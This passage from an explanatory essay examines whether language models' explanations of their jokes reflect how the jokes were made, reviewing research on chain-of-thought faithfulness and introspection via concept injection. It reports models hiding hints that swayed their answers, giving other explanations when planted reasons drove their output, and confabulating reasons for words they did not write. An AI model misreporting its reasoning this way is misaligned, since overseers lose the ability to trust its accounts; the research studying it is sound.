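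The unfinished sentence was the same each time, so the earlier puns must have caused the difference. The larger models evidently make some use of a word's second meaning when they choose an ending. But the set-ups came from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would build a set-up around a pun. It also didn't examine the models' internals. The project's listed next step is to do so, including finding where the double meaning appears and whether suppressing it stops the joke.

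A class exercise from the same course, Northeastern's *Week 4*, has students look for a "pun direction" by comparing average internal states for puns and ordinary sentences. It reports no results, and it suggests measuring the states at the final token, after the model has processed the pun. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of what models' internal components respond to, describes a neuron that fires on the punchline of the joke about a bicycle that couldn't stand up because it was "two-tired". One of the neuron's automatic labels is "jokes involving wordplay or puns" and another is "punctuation". Even if the first label is right, this neuron too responds to a pun that is already written.

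### Why a rhyme is easier to study

A couplet's first line fixes the sound that the second must end on, so researchers know what to look for and where, and they can check thousands of rhymes automatically with a pronouncing dictionary. In a joke, the model usually writes the set-up too. Any plan for the wordplay might begin anywhere in it, or there might be none, and people have to judge whether the result is a pun.

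Rhymes are also easy to replace. If a researcher suppresses "rabbit", the model can use "habit" and still write a sensible couplet. But very few phrases could replace "outstanding in his field" in a joke about a scarecrow with an award. If the punchline fails under steering, it may be because no other pun was available.

A rhyme needs a word with the right sound, while a pun on "field" needs two meanings of the word. A feature for the word "field" could be active even if the model represents only one of those meanings. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning features seem to represent just the planned word, so a feature of that kind would not show that the model was preparing wordplay.

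The two meanings may also compete. *OpenMic* (2026), which describes a system for writing stand-up comedy, argues that many jokes have to keep two readings open until the punchline, whereas predicting the next word often favours a single reading. The paper offers this to explain why models struggle with humour, but does not test it on models' internal states. If it is right, a model might represent one meaning strongly during the set-up and the other only faintly, which would make the second easy to miss.

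### A test for the scarecrow joke

Researchers could adapt the rhyme experiments to this joke on an open model. In *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) have already steered models' outputs towards literal or metaphorical readings by changing the models' internal states.

1. **Separate the two senses.** The researchers give the model many sentences in which "field" means farmland and many in which it means a line of work, and average its internal states at "field" for each group. They subtract the average state for other nouns from both, then remove the part that the two results share. This leaves one direction for each sense.
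2. **Look for both at the end of the set-up.** They measure how strongly each direction is present at the question mark. The word "scarecrow" will suggest farmland in any sentence and "award" will suggest work, so they compare the result with questions such as "Why did the scarecrow need a hat?" and "Why did the lifeguard win an award?"
3. **Remove one sense.** If u is the direction for that sense, scaled to length 1, they replace each internal state h with h′ = h − (h·u)u. They should do this at every token of the set-up, because most of Ma and Rui's models took the rhyme from an earlier word and not from the line break.
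4. **Compare the punchlines.** They let the model answer and also measure the probability of "outstanding" after "Because he was".

The experiment also needs controls. Removing a random direction of the same strength would show whether any disturbance spoils the joke. And because models often mistake pun-like sentences for puns, as Zangari and Marcuzzo found, the researchers should repeat the test on questions that have the form of a joke but no pun. If their endings change just as much, the direction probably represents something about the form.

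| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Neither sense is stronger than in the comparison questions | The pun was not in place before the punchline, or the method missed it |
| Both senses are present, but removing either one leaves "outstanding" just as likely | The model represents the pun but does not need it to write the line |
| Without the sense of a line of work, the scarecrow wins "because he scared the most crows" | Both meanings helped to produce the punchline |
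| A random direction changes the punchline just as much | The intervention damaged the model, so the test shows nothing about the pun |

The third result would support the modest explanation that the model chose the punchline to fit both meanings. It would not show that the model invented the joke, because recalling a joke can also depend on the set-up. Repeating the test on new puns would help. If removing one meaning changed the endings of new jokes but not of the scarecrow joke, the explanation would be faithful only for the new jokes.

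Testing the claim that the model built the set-up around the pun would mean intervening earlier, when it has written only "Why did the". The researchers would remove both senses of "field" there and see whether "scarecrow" became less likely:

P("scarecrow" | both senses removed) < P("scarecrow" | nothing removed)

They would also have to check that removing "field" did not make other openings less likely by the same amount. At this point the model could still tell the joke about the tomato, so any trace of "field" might be faint, and "field" might be only one of several possible endings, as "habit" was alongside "rabbit". But if removing "field" made the scarecrow less likely and did not affect the tomato, the model could truthfully say that the pun helped bring the scarecrow into the joke.

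## Whether reasoning written before the joke shows how it was made

Developers have trained many current models to write reasoning before they answer, so a joke may come after a page of drafts, rejected puns and a line such as "go with the scarecrow". This reasoning is evidence of how the model made the joke, and researchers can read it without the special tools they need to look for a pun in a model's internal states.

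Readers can compare a model's later explanation with the notes it wrote before the joke. If the model says it considered a joke about corn but preferred the scarecrow, readers can check whether the notes mention corn. The model also wrote the notes, so they too may be wrong about what led to the joke. But because the notes come before the joke, a researcher can change them and see whether the model tells a different joke.

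### What the notes record

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) print several jokes with the notes written before them. They used Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It wrote notes and then a joke about the news that the actor Denzel Washington no longer watches films, six times, each time as a different kind of comedian. As a cheerful optimist, it noted that Washington must be afraid of spoilers for his own life, and the joke made the same point. As an observational comedian, it compared him in its notes to the chef Gordon Ramsay ordering nuggets, but the joke compared him to a GPS that announces "I don't do directions, I just wing it."

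If the model later wrote that it chose the GPS because a GPS that won't give directions is absurd, its notes would not confirm this, because they contain no reason for replacing Ramsay with the GPS. They support only the weaker claim that it was looking for someone who avoids the thing they are known for.

Notes also don't show where their first idea came from. If they open with "scarecrow: outstanding in his field", the model may have recalled the whole joke while writing that line.

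When a model writes notes first, some of the chance in its choice of joke also moves into the notes. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* and found that models tended to be more certain of an answer when they had written an explanation first. If jokes work the same way, the random draw that leads to the scarecrow rather than the tomato will mostly happen while the model is writing its notes.

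### Cutting the reasoning short and changing it

The standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had it write a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. Then they cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for the answer again. If the model gives the same answer however little of its reasoning remains, it probably didn't need the reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

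The researchers also inserted errors into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model continued from the error, arrived at 6%, and chose the wrong option.

When the reasoning was replaced with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than with no reasoning at all, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra time to compute. Rewording the reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy, which suggests that the content mattered more than the exact phrasing. The rewording test would be harder to interpret for jokes, because a paraphrase of "outstanding in his field" may lose the pun.

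Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on its reasoning when it needs that reasoning to do the task. If so, reasoning written before a joke should matter least when the model has memorized the joke.

A later study, *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025), added a new conclusion to models' reasoning about multiple-choice questions, sometimes with an argument for it. This is close to swapping the joke a model has chosen. On one set of factual questions, QwQ-32B gave the new answer 13% of the time on average, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters did so 82% of the time. Both had started from the same base model, so the difference probably came from their later training. A third model, made by training the DeepSeek version further with reinforcement learning, gave the new answer 50% of the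 time.

The models could also change their answers after the reasoning ended. On harder questions, most of them gave a different answer roughly 30% of the time or more when they could write an explanation before the answer instead of answering at once. So even detailed notes can leave out a late change, such as the switch from Ramsay to the GPS.

### The same tests on a joke

Suppose a user asks for a joke about farms, and the model writes these notes: "Corn has ears, so it could be a good listener. A scarecrow stands in a field, and a field is also a profession. The scarecrow is better, so use that." It then tells the scarecrow joke. A researcher could edit the notes in several ways and have the model write the joke again.

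| Change to the notes | If the scarecrow joke is just as common | If it becomes much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all of them | The model did not need the notes | Something in the notes helped to produce the joke |
| Delete the sentence about the field | The model did not need to write out the pun first | Writing out the pun helped |
| Change the ending to "The corn is better, so use that" | The model does not follow its stated choice | The stated choice helped to decide the joke |
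| Keep the choice, but give the reason as "children like scarecrows" | The stated reason made little difference | The stated reason mattered |

The researcher should run each version many times, since the model might tell another joke by chance, and should count the pun even if the wording varies slightly. If R stands for the original notes, R′ for the changed ones, c for the request and J for the joke, the effect of the change is

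P(J | c, R) − P(J | c, R′)

For example, the model might write the scarecrow joke 90% of the time with the original notes, 85% without the sentence about the field, and 15% with no notes. The joke would then depend heavily on the notes as a whole but only slightly on that sentence.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to self-explanations, because they usually include a reason as well as a choice. A model might write about the scarecrow regardless of the reason in its notes for choosing it. It would then be right that it preferred the scarecrow to the corn, but wrong that it did so because of the double meaning.

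New puns would again be better subjects, because the word "scarecrow" in the notes may be enough to make the model recall the punchline.

One problem with swapping the choice is that, as Xiong and colleagues point out, a model may ignore a false conclusion because the rest of its reasoning supports the right one. A joke has no right answer, but a model might still go back to the scarecrow because the joke about corn is worse.

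### Whether reasoning makes jokes funnier

Studies of humour generation have mostly tested whether reasoning improves jokes, not whether the jokes depend on it. Ajayi and Mitra trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on jokes alone and on jokes preceded by notes, and had another model judge the results. Of 15 models, the basic version trained on jokes alone came third and the basic version trained with notes came sixth. In a second pair, trained further on preferences between jokes, the jokes-only version came fourth and the notes version fifth, though a different judge put the notes version slightly ahead.

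They call the problem the "explainer trap", because the models that wrote notes often explained the humour in the joke itself. They also cite earlier research in which ordinary step-by-step prompting tended to produce text that was coherent but not funny. These rankings are only rough evidence of what people find funny, because the main judge agreed with the majority of three human evaluators on just 58.3% of 60 pairs of jokes, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

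More structured reasoning may work better. *HUMORCHAIN* (2025) guides a model through several stages based on theories of humour and reports consistent improvements over mainstream methods for humour that involves more than text. Tikhonov and Ivanov's winning competition entry also built its jokes in steps.

But reasoning can affect an answer without improving it. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on a set of logic questions by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other question set except algebra. Notes could likewise lead a model to tell a different joke that is no funnier. The explainer trap may be a sign of this, if analysis from the notes ends up in the joke.

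### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Changing the written reasoning can show whether the model used it, but not whether the reasoning omits something important. To check for omissions, researchers add a hint to the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added cues such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported a similar problem in models trained to reason. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

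Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which a model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young thinks the figure rose because the new hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed.

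The definition of acknowledgement makes a large difference. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while a model used to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint found one in 53.9%. Notes for a joke could be just as ambiguous, since they might contain the word "farm" without acknowledging that the user's earlier remark about a farm had prompted the joke.

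A model may well not mention a casual remark about a farm. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The farm remark is closer to a helpful hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. It replaces the reasoning with three dots in cases that failed the hint test. If the answer changes, the paper counts the reasoning as faithful because the answer depended on it, but an answer can depend on reasoning that isn't accurate.

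The objection is still a good one for jokes. A remark about a farm might make the model think of a scarecrow, and the model might then work out the pun on "field" in its notes. The notes would omit what brought the scarecrow to mind but could still correctly record how the model reached the punchline.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but leave the hint out of its reply. Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. But someone answering a multiple-choice question has little reason to list everything that influenced them, so asking the model directly is more informative.

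In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included an expected item, such as Einstein in that list, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then planted a reason to leave it out in the models' reasoning. The reason was sometimes hostile, such as hatred of humans, and sometimes plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. Afterwards they asked the models why the item was missing. The table gives percentages.

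| Model | Lists that kept the item: hostile reason | Lists that kept the item: plausible reason | Explanations that admitted the hostile reason | Explanations that admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The planted reasons usually changed the lists, but the models often gave other explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The model could clearly still read its reasoning in at least some cases, since one reply described an "emotionally charged instruction" to avoid Einstein.

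Some of the low figures may be misleading. The paper first says the researchers asked the question only when the item was missing, but later says they asked it after all 30,000 lists. If they asked it after every list, some of the explanations concern lists that included the item, so there was no omission to admit. If none of those explanations counted as admissions, DeepSeek-R1 would have admitted the plausible reason in about 63% of the cases where the item was missing, though the hostile one still in only about 7%.

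Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's internal states during these explanations partly matched a pattern associated with flattery, with correlations of up to 0.56. This is consistent with the model trying to please the user, but it doesn't show that the model deliberately hid the reason.

Asking for a joke is more like asking for a list than asking a multiple-choice question, because jokes and lists have no single right answer, yet models keep giving the same ones. But a model has no obvious reason to hide a pun, so the results for plausible reasons are the better guide. A researcher could plant "avoid the scarecrow, everyone has heard it" in the model's notes and then ask why it told the joke about corn. If the model answered only that corn has ears, it would explain the joke correctly but leave out why it hadn't used the scarecrow.

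### When the reasoning is gone

Some chat systems delete the reasoning from the conversation after the model has answered, while others keep it. If the system deletes it and processes the remaining text again, the model has only the request and the joke when the user asks why it told that joke. The notes can then affect the explanation only through the joke they helped to produce:

P(E | c, J, R deleted) = P(E | c, J)

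Suppose that before telling the same joke in two conversations, a model writes notes. In one it works out the scarecrow pun from the two meanings of "field", and in the other it writes "use the famous scarecrow joke". Once the system deletes the notes, the two conversations are identical, so the model is equally likely to give any particular explanation in either. The sceptic is therefore right that the explanation can't show which notes led to the joke.

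The model can still guess correctly. It might say that it looked for a word with two meanings, which would be true for the first set of notes. But it cannot quote the rejected joke about corn, and if the user asks which other jokes it considered, it may invent some. A user who saw the notes on screen might ask why it rejected the corn joke, without realising that the model can no longer see the notes. The model might then make up a reason, much as Copilot apologised for an answer it had never given.

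If the user pasted the notes back into the conversation, or the system never deleted them, the model could describe the corn and the scarecrow accurately. Another model could do so just as well from the same notes. An explanation that matches the notes may therefore be faithful without showing that the model has any information about itself beyond what the notes contain.

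## Whether the later explanation draws on earlier internal states

If an explanation contains more than anyone could read in the notes and the joke, the extra information has to come from the model's internal states. Researchers can test for this by keeping every word of the conversation the same and changing only those states, from their normal values H to H′. With c for the request, J for the joke and E for the explanation, as before, they compare

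P(E | c, J, H) with P(E | c, J, H′)

The model also reads the joke through these states, so a crude change to them could alter the explanation just by making the model misread the words. After each change, the researchers need to check that the model can still repeat the joke exactly. If no change that passes this check ever affects the explanation, the sceptic is right that the explanation draws only on the joke's words.

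The main experiments of this kind use single words and short questions, so they bear on jokes only indirectly.

### Accepting a word it did not write

Lindsey ran one such experiment on nine Claude models, in work first published in October 2025. He showed the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it thought about while reading the sentence. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

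He then repeated the test with the same text but different internal states. To find a pattern that stood for bread, he recorded the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for the same request about 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Lindsey added a multiple of v to the states over the sentence, which come before the answer, a kind of steering he calls concept injection. With the matching concept injected, Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident. In one of his two printed examples, it confidently defended the word as its own. In the other, about bread, it started to justify the word, then backed away from the justification because the reason was so odd.

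Lindsey tried this on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. In one, he injected an unrelated concept to test whether any disturbance would make the model accept the word. In another, he injected the right concept later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, and this did not have a similar effect. Apologies dropped most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but they also dropped in many of the other models.

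So at least one kind of self-report can depend on internal states from before the word in question, which means that models don't always answer questions about their own writing from the text alone. But the model's answer was also wrong, since Lindsey had supplied the word. The model made much the same mistake as the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected.

The model had no information about the injection, so it gave a made-up connection between the sentence and the word as its reason. When someone asks about a joke, the reason matters more than the yes-or-no answer.

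It is also unclear whether the model used its earlier prediction of its own answer, as Lindsey thinks, or computed afresh, from the altered states over the sentence, that "bread" was a likely answer. In the second case, it would have used earlier states, but no record of what it had been about to write.

### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey also tested whether a model could notice and name an injected concept. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He injected nothing in the other trials. The concepts came from a list of 50 words, including "dust", "secrecy" and "algorithms".

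A model steered toward the concept of dust tends to mention dust, so a mention alone would prove little. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The claim has to come first because a tendency to write "dust" doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes" when asked whether it detects a thought.

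Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. When he injected nothing, Anthropic's released models gave no false positives in 100 trials. Injection also did not lead to more yes answers on 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

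In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In another, it began a denial, wrote the word "amphitheaters", and only then remarked that something was odd. By then, it could have noticed the problem by reading its own reply.

The model's success in the main test depended heavily on being told to look for an injected thought, an instruction that someone asking about a joke wouldn't give. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

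Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and that models usually fail. He used only a few prompts, and models never encounter injected concepts in training. He could check whether a reply named the right concept but not other details, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense", and an explanation of a joke consists almost entirely of such details.

He also doubts that a single general ability explains his results. The prefill test worked best with injections at an earlier layer than the detection test did, so the model may use separate, rather narrow mechanisms for the two tasks. A model that can tell whether it meant to write a word may still have no mechanism for reporting how it found a pun.

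The detection test is also limited as evidence about jokes because Lindsey kept steering the model while it replied, so the model could respond to an ongoing disturbance. A model that explains a joke has to use states from a process that has already finished.

### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%. Qwen gave no false positives in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50.

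"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They think a model usually names the concept correctly only because continued steering eventually pushes it to write the word. Two further results support this. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When the researchers stopped steering before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less for injections at the middle and later layers.

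If the same is true of jokes, a model might detect that a punchline was unusual and then give a stock reason for it. "It's a play on words" may be a default answer, like "apple", and it will often be right by luck because so many jokes are puns.

Some of the yes answers may not reflect introspection. At a setting where the main result looked solid, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real. But at many other layers, Qwen answered yes as often about another model as about itself.

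Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also argue, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, that passing the original test is not enough to show introspection, though they don't claim that models lack it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could detect injections with few false positives, much as Claude had. But they often reported an injection when the researchers had manipulated the prompt instead of the internal states. They still confused the two when "the prompt was manipulated" was a possible answer. The models may therefore be sensitive to any irregularity, whether in the prompt or in their internal states.

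A punchline is meant to be irregular, so a model that responds only to irregularity could react to the surprise in the text and appear to be reporting something about how it wrote the joke.

### Testing states after the steering has stopped

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closer to the conditions of a joke explanation. They held the text of the first exchange constant and injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's stored states for that text. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The model could answer correctly only by using information left in the stored states.

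With a plain question, the injection barely raised the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could use its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The same document did not help every model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%.

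| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

The smaller Qwen model did better when the researchers asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". It scored between 68% and 84%, and did best when the extra document was meaningless filler. The researchers say they don't fully understand why. The model could have answered this question from the injected concept itself, without recognising that anyone had injected it.

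The model may also have had more information than its answers showed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts a layer's state into word probabilities as if it were the final layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. This drop may have happened because later training discourages models from claiming to have inner states.

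*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that explanation. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the paper identifies features in Gemma3-27B that make the model answer "no" by default, and other features that can suppress these when there is evidence of an injection. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

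A model that says it has no idea how it came up with a joke may still have relevant information, and a different question might bring some of it out. But this makes self-explanations harder to trust, because the wording that helps one model misleads another, and a user usually can't check which is happening.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the states encoded which concept it was. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and had it choose a number, so that a tendency to write the concept's name would not help. With the best of 24 prompts, layer 62 favoured the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three.

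The model could still often pick out the concept after the steering had stopped, which looks like evidence against Lederman and Mahowald. They reply that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising them as something that happened to it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The disagreement matters less than it seems for joke explanations. If a trace of farmland in the stored states made the model mention farms, its explanation would draw on those states whether or not the model recognised the trace as its own.

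But a good explanation requires much more than naming one concept from a list of nine. To explain the scarecrow joke fully, the model would have to report which word it had represented internally, which meaning of that word had influenced the joke, and whether it had composed the joke or recalled it from training. None of these experiments tested a report with that many parts.

### Which states a model can put into words

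*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) may help explain why models can report some of their internal states and not others. Anthropic's researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for states that make the model ready to say a particular word, even if it never says it.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the state at one layer and token. The researchers calculate how this change would affect the final-layer states at that token and every later one. They average the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

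J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ, then converting the result into word scores the way the model does at its last layer, gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because the lens is meant to find states that would help the model say a word in almost any context, and a state can push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one text.

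Only about 25 words are active in this way at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's states. The rest of its processing is in a form that the lens does not detect.

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. The researchers acknowledge that some connection with what the model says is built in, because the lens finds states that affect the output. They therefore took concept patterns found without the lens and split each into a verbalizable part and a remainder. Swapping the verbalizable parts brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the remainders, even though the remainders made up about 93% of each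 pattern.

They also ran a version of Lindsey's detection test in which they began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. Claude's most likely guess was "elephant", a word that was already active in its states over the user's message. When they injected "lightning" into those earlier states, Claude named lightning instead, and it named the injected concept in most trials overall. Claude did better at naming concepts than Lederman and Mahowald's models, but it had only to name the concept because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection.

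That experiment also suggests how a model could use earlier states in an explanation. The researchers found that about 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers copy verbalizable states from one token to another. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce it. If a model uses more than the text of its joke to explain it, it may well depend on the same heads.

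### What still works when these states are blocked

To find out what the verbalizable states are for, the Anthropic researchers removed the ten most active ones at each token, across a range of layers. Claude could still write fluently, classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and do well on multiple-choice questions. But it became much worse at two-step reasoning questions, analogies, translation and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems suffered less when it could write out its working, presumably because it didn't have to keep intermediate results in its states.

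One experiment shows that a model can use information without being able to report it correctly. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its verbalizable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in good Spanish.

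In that case, different information guided the writing and the report. Whatever led the model to write "outstanding" in its joke might likewise never reach the internal states that its explanation depends on.

What the model is asked to do also affects which labels appear in the lens. When the researchers asked in advance which part of speech would come next in a passage, the word "adjective" appeared in the lens as the model read. When they asked it only to predict the next word, it chose a suitable adjective, but the label never appeared. People usually ask about a joke only after the model has told it, when its internal states from telling the joke can no longer change. Those states may therefore contain no label such as "pun" or "old joke", although the model can still work one out when it answers.

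### Deliberate wordplay and recalled jokes

The same paper has an example of planning that resembles the rabbit couplet. Claude was given the line "The soldier marched into the night" and continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed that "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word was therefore among the states the model can put into words, and it also affected the word before it.

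This suggests that models may explain deliberate wordplay more accurately than jokes they recall, though no experiment described here tested it. To work out the scarecrow joke, a model has to relate an award to a scarecrow through a word that suits both. That resembles the two-step questions, which depend on verbalizable states, so some of what shaped the joke would be in a form the model can report. A model that recites the joke is continuing a familiar text, which resembles the tasks that models can still do without those states. It might then have little to report and would give the usual explanation instead.

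The evidence for this inference is mixed. Blocking the verbalizable states also made Claude worse at trivia questions, even though these mostly test memory. Some kinds of recall may therefore depend on such states, possibly including recall of a memorised joke. Even if a state is reportable, the model may not use it when explaining the joke.

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so, like a feature for a planned word, it could show "field" without showing which meaning the model represented. To tell the meanings apart, a researcher would have to look for related words, such as "crops" and "career". The Anthropic researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, so failing to find the second meaning would not prove that it was absent.

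### A punchline the model did not write

Researchers could adapt the prefill test to jokes by supplying an ending. After "Why did the scarecrow win an award?", they might insert "Because he never left his post" as if it were the model's own answer. The joke works because "post" can mean a guard's station or a wooden pole. But if the model had predicted "outstanding in his field", a denial that the supplied ending was its own would be justified.

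Researchers would first ask the model many times, with nothing injected, whether it had meant to end the joke that way. It might say yes fairly often, because this ending makes sense, unlike "bread". They would then inject the concept "post" into the states over the set-up and ask again. If the model accepted the punchline as intended more often than after an unrelated injection, and injecting "post" only after the punchline did not have this effect, Lindsey's result would extend to jokes.

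That would show only that the model's earlier states affect whether it claims the punchline as its own. To test its explanation, the researchers could inject "sentry" in some trials and "fence" in others, stop the steering, and ask which meaning of "post" it had thought of first. As in the test with nine concepts, the model should answer by choosing a number from a shuffled list. If a stands for choosing the guard, the effect is

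P(a | c, J, H with "sentry") − P(a | c, J, H with "fence")

If the explanation comes from the text alone, the difference should be zero. But a positive difference could also mean that the injection changed how the model reads "post". To check for this, the researchers should also ask the model which meaning most listeners would notice first. If both answers shifted by the same amount, the model might just be reading the joke differently. A larger shift in the answer about its own thinking would be better evidence that it was reporting something about its earlier states.

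The model still would not have written the punchline, so its explanation could not be faithful to how the joke was written. In a stricter version, the model would write the ending itself while the researchers steered it towards "sentry" or "fence", and they would keep only the trials in which it wrote exactly the same words under both kinds of steering. The jokes would then be identical but produced differently. The researchers would also have to preserve the model's stored states until it had answered, because reprocessing the joke without the steering would erase the difference they were asking about.

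## Whether the explanation predicts what the model would write

Users of a commercial chatbot can send it a slightly different request and check whether its earlier explanation helps them predict the reply, even though they can't steer its internal states.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that fails this test. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation is plausible, but it misleads readers about what GPT-4 would write.

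An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps people predict the model's answers to changed versions of an input, called counterfactuals. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks with two possible answers each. When an explanation implied an answer to a new question, the model gave that answer about 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. How plausible people found an explanation was unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers.

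The researchers also made a model justify answers it had rejected, much as people in the choice blindness experiments justified choosing the wrong photograph. The share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The method can therefore detect an explanation that has little to do with what the model chose.

### Removing and editing words

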